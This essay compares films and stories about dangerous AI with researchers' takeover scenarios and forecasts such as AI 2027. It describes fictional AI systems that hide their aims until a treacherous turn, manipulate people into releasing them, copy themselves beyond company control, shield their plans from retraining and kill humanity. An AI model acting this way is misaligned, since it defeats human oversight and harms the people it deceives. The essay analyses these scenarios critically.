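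Forecasts for brain emulation vary. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* finds it plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, but in decades rather than the next few years. Its author originally hoped that emulation would make AI safer but is now less sure, because AI is advancing so quickly. If a superintelligence appears in the next few years, it will almost certainly not be an upload. Advanced AI may instead come first and work out how to copy a brain, reversing the order of events in the film.

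### Should they have trusted it?

The uploaded mind in *Transcendence* cures people and cleans rivers, so its intentions are harder to judge than Skynet's, which are clear once it launches its missiles. The other characters have to decide whether to trust a power they can no longer check.

The upload's good works are only weak evidence that it means well. Suppose Evelyn thinks it equally likely that the upload means well and that it is only gathering strength. A well-meaning upload would cure a blind man with a probability of, say, 95%. A scheming one might do the same with a probability of 90%, because it would want volunteers and goodwill. After seeing the cure, Evelyn should raise her confidence that the upload means well from 50% to only about 51%. Its behavior once it no longer needed anyone's cooperation would be better evidence, but by then her opinion would make no difference. Bostrom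 calls the moment when such a machine stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

The ending gives stronger evidence. A machine that cared only about its own survival would not have accepted the virus to save Max. The upload also tells Evelyn that it did everything for her, because she had wanted to repair the damage people had done to nature, and Max concludes in the closing voiceover that Will made the garden so that he and Evelyn could be together. Most viewers will take this to mean that the machine was Will and that he meant well. The sacrifice is slightly harder to interpret because some of the particles survive in the garden, and a machine that knew part of itself was safe there would have had less to lose.

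Some of the objections to the upload hold even if it means well. It gives itself control over its patients' bodies and releases its particles into everyone's air and water without asking. Williamson's humanoids mean no harm either. People need some way to correct a well-meaning power when it makes a mistake, and in the film they have none. As Baum pointed out, the characters destroy the upload only because it lets them, and with a real AI they might never get the chance.

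Baum was unsure whether they should have taken it. He argued that killing the upload was wrong if the networks are gone for good, because humanity will then never leave Earth. Earth will remain habitable for at most about a billion years, and a civilisation that spread through space could last far longer. He thought killing it was right if people can restore the networks, because they gain time to think and will be more careful next time. The case against killing the upload relies on its good record, which Baum took as a sign that it would probably go on doing good. The example of the blind man suggests that the record is weak evidence, and a machine that can do so much good could also do as much harm.

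His comments on how the characters got into this position are more persuasive. They rush the upload without testing it because Will is dying. RIFT's violence then makes matters worse at every stage. The shooting leads to the upload, the raid leads Evelyn to connect it to the internet, and a video meant to horrify the public brings in new volunteers.

### The article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

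*Transcendence* opened in the United States on 18 April 2014 and did badly. It took $103 million worldwide against a budget of at least $100 million, and audiences polled on the opening weekend gave it a C+. Rotten Tomatoes counted only 19% of reviews as favourable. *Transcendence Movie Review* (Corliss, 2014), in *Time*, called the film "provocative but ponderous", and other critics complained about holes in the plot. Richard Roeper of the *Chicago Sun-Times*, an exception, gave it an A.

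Within days of the premiere, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the film as the occasion for an article about real AI. CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* gives the original title, which began "Transcending Complacency". The blogger Eugene Wei had quoted the article by 22 April in *We should take Skynet seriously*. The Independent published the better-known version, *Stephen Hawking*, on 1 May.

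The scientists warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction, though tempting with *Transcendence* in cinemas, could be "our worst mistake in history". They thought self-driving cars and Siri would probably look minor beside what the coming decades would bring. Because everything civilisation offers comes from human intelligence, they argued, machines that magnified it might help to end war, disease and poverty. But they also noted that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a brain does, and that machines able to improve their own design could bring about the intelligence explosion Good had described, though perhaps not as in the film. Such machines might outsmart financial markets, invent more than human researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand.

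The physical argument is sound, but it shows only that superintelligence is possible, not when anyone will build it or how it will behave. The scientists mostly asked for research, and a serious possibility is enough to justify that.

They also wrote that the short-term effects of AI depend on "who controls it" and the long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all". Autonomous weapons, one of their examples of a near-term danger, raise the question of who gives the orders. The characters in *Transcendence* argue about this too. Will refuses government money, while his former mentor works with the authorities. Once the upload is on the internet, it hardly matters whose laboratory it came from. The two questions are connected because rivals competing to control AI have less time to find out whether it can be controlled.

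The best-known passage in The Independent article asks readers to imagine that a superior alien civilisation sends a message saying it will arrive in a few decades. The article doubts that humanity would reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", but says people were treating AI in much this way. The comparison shows that decades of warning are a reason to start preparing, and that nobody would need proof of the aliens' hostility to do so.

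The comparison with an alien message is misleading in two respects. Such a message would establish that the aliens exist and roughly when they will land, but in 2014 AI researchers disagreed about whether superintelligence was possible and when it might arrive. People also couldn't stop the aliens from coming, whereas they build AI themselves and can choose what to build and whether to delay it. However, they also profit from building AI, and no company would have had a commercial reason to bring the aliens here sooner.

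The scientists complained that hardly anyone did serious research on these issues outside a few non-profit institutes, and named four. They had a stake in the matter, since a notice from the University of Cambridge (2014) describes Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as advisers to one of the four, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Another, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, directed by Nick Bostrom, repeated the complaint on its website.

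### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* that summer. Until then, readers interested in the subject had relied mainly on conference papers, edited volumes and books by journalists. Bostrom gave them a single long argument and a vocabulary they could use without having seen a film.

Two of Bostrom's claims bear on *Transcendence*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that a mind of almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. A mind as able as Einstein's could in principle want only to count blades of grass. On this view, an intelligence does not become kinder as it grows, so the upload's kindness would have to come from Will. Bostrom combined this thesis with the second claim, instrumental convergence, to argue that a superintelligence would be catastrophic unless its makers chose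 its goals with great care. His colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an AI ordered to keep people safe and happy, which might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

Bostrom also described the speed of a takeoff as the effort that goes into improving the machine divided by the difficulty of improving it. He expected effort to jump once a machine could do most of the work on itself. Whether Good's loop keeps accelerating depends on the same balance between research speed and difficulty.

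Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book. Musk, who appears as himself in the audience for Will's speech in *Transcendence*, gave $10 million for AI safety research, including $1.5 million for a centre led by Bostrom. Newspaper columnists answered that the AI of the day was far too limited to worry about. Brundage thought they had missed the point. He wrote that even if highly intelligent AI was decades away, keeping it safe would be hard enough to justify serious research now. He judged the book by far the best work on the subject, but thought it offered too little practical advice, such as how to get competing companies to cooperate.

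He collected more substantial objections from specialists. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it, and one project is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more spending on a technology makes it improve faster, which casts doubt on the numerator of Bostrom's fraction. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, suspected that complexity might limit how far intelligence can increase, and pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. In 2023 Bengio changed his mind about the urgency of the problem, and has since become one of the most prominent scientists warning that people could lose control of AI.

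## Which stories come closest to the researchers' scenarios?

In Bostrom's argument, an AI system with a misaligned goal improves itself, behaves well for a time and then takes over in a way that nobody can reverse. A story can be compared with this sequence on five points: where the system's goal comes from, how its ability grows, whether it hides its aims, how fast events move and how the story ends.

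| Work | Origin of the goal | Growth of ability | Hidden aims? | Speed | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | Asimov's three laws | New physics, then more hardware | Hardly | Hours | People live in a simulation until the machine breaks down |
| *Friendship Is Optimal* | One sentence from its maker | Better hardware, then whole planets | Partly | Decades | Contented uploads, no Earth |
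| *Ex Machina* | Unexplained | An engineer builds each new model | Yes | A week | The machine escapes |
| *AI 2027* (worse ending) | Training | AI systems do the research | Yes | About three years | Extinction |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Training | More chips, later a redesign | Yes | Slow, then very fast | Extinction |
| Last two *Mission: Impossible* films | Unexplained | Spreads through networks | Yes | Days, once it attacks | One man traps it |

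*AI 2027* comes closest to the researchers' scenarios, but forecasters wrote it to describe what they expected. Novelists and film-makers also had to entertain an audience, yet some of their stories passed one or two of the tests years earlier.

### *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*

Roger Williams wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and published it in 2002. Its hero, Lawrence, builds talking computers that obey Asimov's three laws, partly so that the military will have no use for them. A chip company gives him processors that communicate instantly, and he assembles ten million of them into Prime Intellect. When a man fires a rifle at Lawrence in a television studio, Prime Intellect refuses to appear in public with him again. Lawrence orders it to, but its duty to protect him under the first law outranks its duty to obey him under the second. He could edit its memory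 of the shooting, but he is too proud of the machine to change it.

In Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, the takeoff follows from the same law. The company threatens to close the project, so the machine looks for a discovery valuable enough to save it. In less than a minute it finds a theory of physics that lets it move matter at will. It then scans the neighbourhood and finds a hospital where Caroline, a woman of 106, is dying of a morphine overdose. It may not let her die through inaction, so it restarts her heart and removes the morphine. She is still frail, and the machine knows little about medicine but cannot stop monitoring her to study it. It therefore spends 20 minutes copying its circuits into a spare silicon crystal, creating a machine nearly ten times as powerful. The extra capacity lets it read a medical encyclopaedia, from which it learns that everyone on Earth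 will eventually die of old age unless something prevents it.

Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* shows unusually clearly how a machine could start improving itself for a harmless reason, and how people could then lose control of it. Lawrence, who created Prime Intellect, dictates three new rules. The machine accepts a ban on altering people without their permission and a ban on reading their minds, but rejects a ban on manipulating their surroundings without permission because that would stop it from helping Caroline. Lawrence could still try the circuit breakers in the basement, but he can't bring himself to kill what he has made. When an official calls in a nuclear strike, Prime Intellect has already made all the world's radioactive material harmless.

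Almost six centuries later, everyone lives in a simulation where nobody can die. Some people have asked Prime Intellect to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains and have done nothing else since. It also keeps 400 inhabited alien worlds in storage because it fears what might happen if it restarted them, and it will not let Lawrence change anything.

The machine keeps a number for how strongly its laws count against undoing what it has done, and it will undo it if the number falls below 1. Caroline, who hates her new life, argues the number down from 4.6. She tells the machine that people lost in permanent pleasure are as good as dead, and that given eternity everyone will join them, so the rescue will have caused more deaths than it prevented. The number drops to 1.12. Lawrence agrees with her, which brings it to 1.002, and then asks for the pleasure treatment himself. The number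 falls to 0.999 and the simulation collapses. Lawrence and Caroline wake in an empty world, apparently mortal again.

Caroline argues Prime Intellect into a breakdown, which works because the machine has no fixed definition of a human being, a term that appears in every law it obeys. People could hardly count on doing the same to a superintelligence. In a later essay, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams called the machine "under-engineered". Its laws serve people's immediate desires and do not separate short-term tasks from the ultimate purposes that should govern them. He also expected a real superintelligence to reach a plateau far below Prime Intellect, since such powers may not be physically possible. Much of the machine's power in the novel comes from a lucky discovery in physics, whereas the researchers' argument depends on intelligence to produce such power.

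### *Friendship Is Optimal*

*Friendship is Optimal*, a novella that a writer known as Iceman published online in 2012, is fan fiction about the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Members of LessWrong helped to edit it. In the story, Hanna, who runs a games studio, has already had to shut down one AI that seemed to want to take over the world. She worries that somebody else will build a worse one, so she builds a safe one first. The toy company Hasbro pays for the work because it wants an online game. According to TV Tropes, the new AI, CelestAI, has a single drive: to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies".

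CelestAI soon works out that she could satisfy people's values better if they lived inside the game. She invents a form of uploading that destroys the body, and offers it first to the terminally ill. Hanna's rules forbid her to coerce anyone or upload them without consent, but do not require that people understand what they agree to. David, a lonely student, gives in when CelestAI plays on his failures with women. Lars, a businessman at the studio, agrees after she gets him drunk. As people leave, essential jobs go undone and life outside gets worse, which gives the rest another reason to follow. The last man on Earth dies without uploading, and CelestAI turns the planet into computers. On other worlds she uploads the aliens who fit Hanna's definition of "human" and treats the others as raw material.

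Hanna gets nearly everything right. Her machine, CelestAI, understands people perfectly, cares whether they are satisfied and follows the letter of every restriction. She still destroys other civilisations because of a small gap in a definition, which illustrates Bostrom's point that goals must be chosen with great care. CelestAI is also more believable than most fictional manipulators because she seldom has to lie, and manipulates people by choosing which truths to tell and when.

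Readers disagree about whether the ending is horrible. The uploaded ponies are happy, healthy and practically immortal. The LessWrong essay *varieties of doom* calls the novella "quasi-utopian", while TV Tropes classifies it as cosmic horror and observes that some readers miss the warning.

Iceman has since changed his mind about how realistic *Friendship is Optimal* is. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), he wrote that "Nothing looks like CelestAI!" He had based her on the theory of the time, in which an AI has an explicit formula for what it values and calculates how to get as much of it as possible. Neither the Go program AlphaGo nor the GPT language models had such a formula, and he did not consider any existing system an agent in the theory's sense. Companies now sell models that carry out long tasks by themselves, which weakens his second point more than his first.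 These models' tendencies still come from training, and no programmer can set their goals by typing in one sentence.

### *Ex Machina*

Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), which Eden thought more rational than *The Terminator*, has a cast of four and takes place in one house. Caleb, a young programmer at a search-engine company, wins a week with its founder, Nathan, who wants him to judge whether Ava, a robot who lives behind glass, has a mind. Nathan shaped her mind with data from his search engine, which he values as a record of how people think.

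Ava causes power cuts that switch off the cameras, and during them she warns Caleb that Nathan is lying to him. She asks about his life, dresses up for him and says she would like to go on a date with him. Caleb learns that Nathan will wipe her memory to make the next model, so he plans to get Nathan drunk and reprogram the locks. Nathan then reveals that he had given Ava a reason to escape and one possible means, Caleb, and was really testing whether she could use him. Nathan believes he has discovered the plan in time, but Caleb changed the locks the night before. Ava and another robot kill Nathan. Ava leaves Caleb locked in and takes the helicopter that was meant for him.

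Until the door opens in *Ex Machina*, Ava's behaviour is consistent both with loving Caleb and with only needing him to let her out. An observer can learn very little about her motives from it, just as with the upload's cures in *Transcendence*. She escapes by influencing Caleb, who has access to the controls, rather than by breaking through Nathan's glass and steel. Vinge's imaginary prisoner would similarly have to influence his masters to get out.

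The film does less well on the other tests. Nathan's earlier robots also wanted to leave, and nobody explains why, although the threat of erasure gives Ava a good reason. She is cleverer than two men but not a superintelligence, and she does not redesign herself. Garland also leaves her plans open. In the last scene she stands at a busy crossing, where she had told Caleb she would like to go and watch people.

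### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story with graphs and long technical appendices. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before, and his co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. Kokotajlo had written a similar piece in 2021. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, that earlier piece could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed.

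*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its models to build the next. In early 2026 Agent-1 makes research on algorithms 50% faster. In March 2027 Agent-3 can write software better than any human, and the research runs at four times normal speed. By September Agent-4 has made it about 50 times faster than normal, so a year of progress takes a week.

In "AI 2027", Agent-4's training rewards it for succeeding at tasks and for appearing honest. It comes to care about success and to regard human control as an obstacle, although nobody gave it a bad goal. When OpenBrain asks it to design Agent-5, it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The staff find signs of this, someone tells the press, and a committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

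The reader can then choose between two endings. In one, the company carries on, and the American and Chinese systems reach an agreement with each other and then kill humanity with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and builds a system whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a handful of people control the most powerful technology in history.

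Much of the criticism concerned the mathematics behind the dates. The forecast measured progress by the length of task an AI can complete, in human working time. In one version of the model, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the last, so *r* in the earlier self-improvement example would be 0.9. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, all the doublings together take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 45 months. The curve therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever task length it starts from. Critics objected that this assumption, rather than the data, produced the early date. AI Futures Project has since conceded much of the point. In August 2026 it listed among the "huge weaknesses" of its task-length method that people disagree about how sharply the curve bends and so get vastly different predictions.

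Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised the ending of *AI 2027*. He pointed out that the machines in the story develop highly advanced biotechnology while human defences stay about where they are today. A world that could cure most diseases by 2029 would presumably also have better air filters, faster vaccines and AI systems guarding its computers. Those defences wouldn't help much if every capable AI system belonged to the conspiracy, as in the story, so the disagreement depends on whether one project can get far ahead of all the others.

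### How the dates have moved

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was never the group's joint best guess. Lifland explained on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028, and Lifland's was even later.

During 2025 the *AI 2027* authors moved their forecasts later. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows their median dates for a "superhuman coder" drifting towards FutureSearch's own, more cautious forecast, until Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the size of that change for a slightly weaker milestone, the "automated coder", which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's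 median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August the group had a simpler method. They estimated how many times faster engineers work with AI, subtracted 1, and assumed that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2 times, the doubling time at five months and the speedup from an automated coder at 20 times. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028. With a doubling time of eight months, it would arrive in the middle of 2029. Nobody has measured the present speedup well. Engineers at Anthropic put it at about 4 times in a survey, while METR found between 1.04 and 1.2 times in a study and warned that its figures were probably too low.

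The group also compared its story with real events and found that real progress had run at 70–90% of the fictional pace. The story's chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, held up well. So did its prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind, since the measured gap was about seven months. But the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, which it does in the story by mid-2026. The group called its forecast of public interest in AI its biggest error. For its new dates, the group assumed that nobody would deliberately slow the work down. Brendan Halstead, who has joined the forecasting team, thought the group's model was overconfident. He put the chance of an automated coder arriving by January 2030 at 60%, compared with the model's 70%.

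### The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (September 2025), is mostly argument, but its middle part is a story about an AI called Sable. A company called Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to work on difficult mathematics. Sable has a long memory and does not reason in English, so nobody can follow its thoughts. During the night it realises that it could get more of what it wants if people did not control it. It also arranges its thoughts so that further training will not remove its plan.

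Sable copies itself to computers outside the company, steals money and recruits people, many of whom don't know who they work for. At first it doesn't redesign itself, because it can't be sure that a cleverer version would want the same things. Sable releases a virus that causes cancer, both to keep people from building a rival and to make them depend on Sable. The survivors give Sable more and more computing power to search for cures. Once Sable has solved its own alignment problem, it becomes a superintelligence and uses up the Earth.

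The detail about alignment is the story's best addition to the usual plot. Skynet turns off learning in its Terminators for a similar reason, but Sable applies the same caution to itself. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect events to unfold as they do in the story. They compare their position to that of a chess player who faces a much stronger opponent and can predict the loss but not the moves.

Reviewers objected to both the story and this defence of it. Scott Alexander agreed with much of the book, but thought the sudden leap in Sable's ability made the plot sound like needlessly dramatic science fiction. He preferred the gradual progress of *AI 2027*. In *jdp reviews iabied*, the blogger jdp blamed a slump in alignment research partly on Yudkowsky's circle for "overinvesting" in the idea of AI systems that acquire a goal in training and conceal it.

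Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the most general complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argued that if a well-behaved AI may only be waiting for its chance, good behaviour can never count against the theory, and the first decisive test is the catastrophe itself. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work, and they wrote the essay to answer people who say that this will destroy the world. Their business interest doesn't make the complaint wrong. The complaint is strongest against the claim that everyone will certainly die. The weaker claim that training can produce hidden goals can be tested, because researchers can look for such goals in systems too weak to do much harm.

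### Studio films since 2023

The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025) is the Entity, an American cyberweapon that has escaped human control. In the first film's opening scene, it makes a Russian submarine crew detect a nonexistent enemy vessel, and the torpedo they fire turns back and sinks them. It then falsifies intelligence and imitates voices, while governments compete to own it instead of destroying it. In the second film, it takes over the nuclear powers' missiles one country at a time and plans to survive the war in a fortified data vault in South Africa.

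The Entity deceives people better than Skynet does. It has some plan for surviving its own war, but none for keeping the power stations running afterwards. The story doesn't explain its purpose. The agent Ethan Hunt defeats it with its original source code, which he recovers from the wreck, and the help of a quick-handed thief, who pulls out the drive it has fled into at exactly the right instant. The plot depends on confining it to that one drive, because software that can copy itself anywhere would otherwise be very hard to catch.

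*M3GAN* (released in the United States in January 2023) matches the researchers' scenarios more closely on goals. A robot doll told to protect a girl from physical and emotional harm kills people who upset her, following a directive like Williamson's but for a single child. In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), a military contractor has used the doll's design to build Amelia, a soldier who appears to rebel but is actually being steered by an anti-AI campaigner who wants to frighten the public. M3GAN, who has survived by hiding in her maker's household devices, asks for a new body, promises that she has changed and finally sacrifices herself. Trusting her turns out well, whereas Caleb suffers for similar trust in *Ex Machina*, but the humans in both films have no way to know beforehand whether the machine is trustworthy.

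In other recent films, the danger comes from something other than the machine or is played for comedy. In *The Creator* (2023), people go to war against peaceful robots over a nuclear explosion that the robots' side blames on human error. *Mercy* (2026) gives an accused detective 90 minutes to prove his innocence to an AI judge, who ends up helping him. In Gore Verbinski's comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026), a man from the future recruits the customers of a Los Angeles diner to save the world from a rogue AI. None of these films shows AI systems doing AI research, the step that takes up most of *AI 2027*.

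### Argument, illustration or persuasion?

Each detail that makes a scenario easier to picture also makes it less likely to come true. If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening as described, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that vague statements are more often true, but that working through specific events is useful even if the particular sequence is improbable.

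The ending could still be probable despite the low figure, since other sequences could lead to it. But the figure does mean that a story alone cannot prove its ending likely. A writer also needs a reason, independent of the plot, why most paths lead to the same outcome, such as instrumental convergence. Sable's virus illustrates the argument in the rest of the book, so readers can't judge that argument, or the probability of extinction, by how far-fetched or gripping they find the virus. Good-story bias, the tendency to judge a scenario likely because it makes a satisfying story, affects even careful writers.

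A story can still support an argument by showing that something is possible. People often ask how a computer program could possibly hurt anyone, and one coherent example is enough to refute the claim that it couldn't. Writing the example out also exposes gaps. A writer describing a machine takeover has to decide who runs the electricity grid the next morning, a detail that *The Terminator* could leave out. In Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024), a room of television writers repeatedly runs into such difficulties.

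*AI 2027* also has a use that the others lack. Because it contains dates and quantities, Kokotajlo can compare it with real events, measure how fast the world is moving along the course it describes, and adjust the forecast. This method works only while events roughly follow that course. So far it has tested the chapters about coding and money, but it can't yet test whether a system like Agent-4 would turn against its makers.

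The group also wanted to persuade. In the announcement, Kokotajlo and Lifland hoped the story would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare for what's ahead". Critics suspected that adding technical appendices to a thriller made the plot seem more credible than the models justified, since few readers would check the appendices. Because the group published the models, critics could at least find the faults in them, which is impossible with the Entity. In July 2026 the group followed *AI 2027* with a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

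## Why do films usually let humanity win?

In most films about dangerous AI, people stop it, as Ethan Hunt does at the end of *The Final Reckoning* when he traps the Entity on a single drive just in time. Jason Boyd sorted 157 films about AI by outcome in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*. People avert the threat in 81 films, 56 have no doom, and 20 end in full doom, which means that machines destroy, enslave or permanently rule humanity. The no-doom group includes melancholy films such as *Her*, in which the machines leave without conquering anyone. People stop the threat in four out of five of the 101 films that have a serious one.

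The count is rough. Boyd, a science fiction author, gives the number of films as 61 at one point. He defines a category for threats that are unresolved at the end but leaves it out of the results, and he puts the share of full doom at one in nine, when 20 out of 157 is about one in eight. Some of his labels are also debatable. He counts *The Terminator* as averted, although the nuclear war is still to come, and lists *Oblivion* (2013) as full doom, although its hero destroys the enemy machine.

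Mistakes like these would have to be very common to change the pattern. If 20 of the averted films really belonged under full doom, averted films would still outnumber full-doom films 61 to 40. The choice of films is more uncertain, because Boyd gives no rule for selecting them, and famous films may end differently from forgotten ones. His figures support the word "usually" but not an exact percentage.

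### What a plot needs

The reasons are partly commercial. Boyd points out that total doom is hard to resolve, turn into a series or send audiences home with. But a story in which a superintelligence wins quickly would be hard to write even if the producer didn't care about sequels.

Audiences want a villain they can see. Skynet stays off screen in the first two *Terminator* films, so a robot played by Arnold Schwarzenegger frightens the audience instead. A body also gives the hero something to shoot, crush or unplug. Real software has copies and backups in many places, but films tend to put the AI on one server that the hero can destroy. The machines on Boyd's list that win are often the ones without a single body. Colossus controls the missiles, and the machines in *The Matrix* control everything their prisoners see. A superintelligence would have good reason to stay out of sight until nobody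 could stop it, but then the film would have no villain to show.

Suspense also requires opponents who are fairly evenly matched. Some writers narrow the gap by having the machine underestimate people, as when HAL doubts that Bowman can get through the emergency airlock without a helmet. Others give people an advantage that the machine lacks. In Boyd's account, this is often love, sacrifice, improvisation or a refusal to make the logical move. But being unpredictable doesn't make someone a stronger opponent. A beginner at chess who moves at random will surprise a grandmaster and lose even faster. The hero's odds are worse still because he normally has to survive several confrontations. If he had a 1% chance in each of three, his chance of surviving them all would be one in a million.

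Finally, the hero's choices have to matter, preferably near the end of the film. If people can keep control of a superintelligence, the important choices probably come much earlier, when engineers decide how to train a system and managers decide whether to delay it. Many people share these decisions, and few of them know at the time which ones will matter. Once the machine is far ahead, the hero's choices can no longer change the outcome. *Terminator 2* partly avoids this problem by having Miles Dyson destroy his research before anyone has built Skynet.

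Human extinction itself can be filmed. In *On the Beach* (1959), the last survivors of a nuclear war wait in Australia for the fallout to reach them, and *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) ends with the explosions that will make the Earth uninhabitable. In both films people caused the disaster and the drama is between people, so the bombs don't have to be characters.

### What film-makers ask Stuart Russell

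A couple of years before Stuart Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, a film director asked him to consult on a movie. According to NZ Herald's *Artificial intelligence*, the director complained that there was too much doom and gloom.

Film-makers often contact Russell about superintelligence. In Aventine's podcast interview *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, he said they typically ask him to explain how the humans in their film could outwit a machine that is threatening to take over the world. He tells them he can't, "just sort of by definition", because a machine that people could outwit would not really be superintelligent. He added that if HAL had been superintelligent, it would have killed everyone in an instant and there wouldn't have been much of a movie.

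We can conclude less about who would win from the definition of superintelligence than Russell's answer suggests. A superintelligence is better than people at thinking, but it might begin with few resources, and even a grandmaster can lose after giving up enough pieces. People could also avoid the contest by building a different kind of machine. Russell proposes one that is uncertain about what people want. It would therefore have a reason to let people switch it off and to ask permission before doing anything drastic, such as changing the acidity of the oceans to fix the climate.

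If this worked, it would make a happy ending but probably a dull climax, because the machine would ask a question and somebody would say no. The writer would also have to decide what happens next. Russell told his interviewer that he had been looking in science fiction for a picture of people living alongside much more capable machines, and that writers have struggled for centuries to imagine a utopia anyone would want to live in. He didn't like the idea of AI as humanity's parent, or of people as animals in a zoo. He recalled a character in the television series *Humans* who asks why anyone should train for seven years to become a doctor when a machine can learn the job in seven seconds. A director who wants a less gloomy film therefore has to find a new source of conflict as well as a way for humanity to survive.

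### *Writing Doom*

Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024) is about this difficulty. A team of television writers has to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season. A newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning joins them, and they argue about how and why such a machine would be an antagonist. One example adapts Bostrom's paper-clip machine to a game of chess.

The superintelligence is only an idea for a script, so Shepherd doesn't have to show it or invent a way to defeat it. The conflict is between the writers, who are visible, evenly matched and free to change their minds. Making the film about the argument instead of the event solves the dramatic problem, but that approach might be hard to repeat over a television season.

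The film won a contest for creative work on the risks of superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), the contest drew more than 180 entries, and the organisers had planned five prizes of $10,000 but liked Shepherd's film so much that they added a grand prize of $20,000. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and it told entrants that humanity should expect to lose control of such machines by default. The prize is good evidence that the film explains the argument clearly, but not that the argument is correct.

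Another winner, Karl von Wendt's "The Great Plan", leaves the gap in intelligence open. Officials carry out a plan that nobody may question, and the audience never learns what all the new data centres are for. Even one of these judges, though, praised a short story about runaway AI because "it's not all doomy".

### Good-story bias

Films that nearly always end in rescue could affect how likely people think rescue is. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom argued that if films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories, because those seem more familiar. He called this tendency *good-story bias*.

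He asked his readers to recall the last film they had seen in which humanity dies out suddenly, with no warning and no successor. Such an ending might be much more probable than heroes fighting off monsters or robot warriors, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. He advised anyone who suspects the bias to give more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones. He thought this would lead them to assign more probability to the dangers that are hardest to turn into a story, and might also raise their estimate of the total risk.

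Bostrom offered this as a supposition and did not measure how strongly films affect anyone's estimates. He described the evidence on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous, and warned that even firm evidence about personal risks might not apply to human extinction.

### Reasoning from fictional evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no story can serve as a forecast, even after correcting for particular distortions. A forecaster can spread belief over many possibilities, but an author has to choose one, even if the characters are unsure what will happen. He illustrated this with a parody in which the hero carries the only effective weapon onto an alien spacecraft. The weapon has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword, a 20% chance of being an iron crowbar and a 45% chance of being a black discus from Stonehenge.

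A film can mislead people even when they know it is fiction. Yudkowsky observed that people who had seen the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. Yet when he raised the subject of very intelligent AI, some of them asked whether it hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as though the war had really happened on another planet. He once made the same mistake. When someone cited a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that linking brains to computers would not make people much more intelligent, Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware. He then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

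Yudkowsky's most useful point is that asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, singles out one possibility from an enormous number. He compared it to a claim that takes 100 bits of evidence to establish, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. The first 98 bits reduce them to four, and the last two choose among those four. Anyone who begins by debating *The Matrix* has skipped almost all of the evidence needed to single it out. The film also brings to mind robot armies and a long war, so people are more likely to discuss who would win than to ask how many different kinds of mind engineers could build or what anyone could do beforehand.

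### Five plausible steps

Each extra step makes a scenario less likely, and this applies to film plots too. If a film has five main steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole plot has about a 33% chance of happening.

| Step | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|
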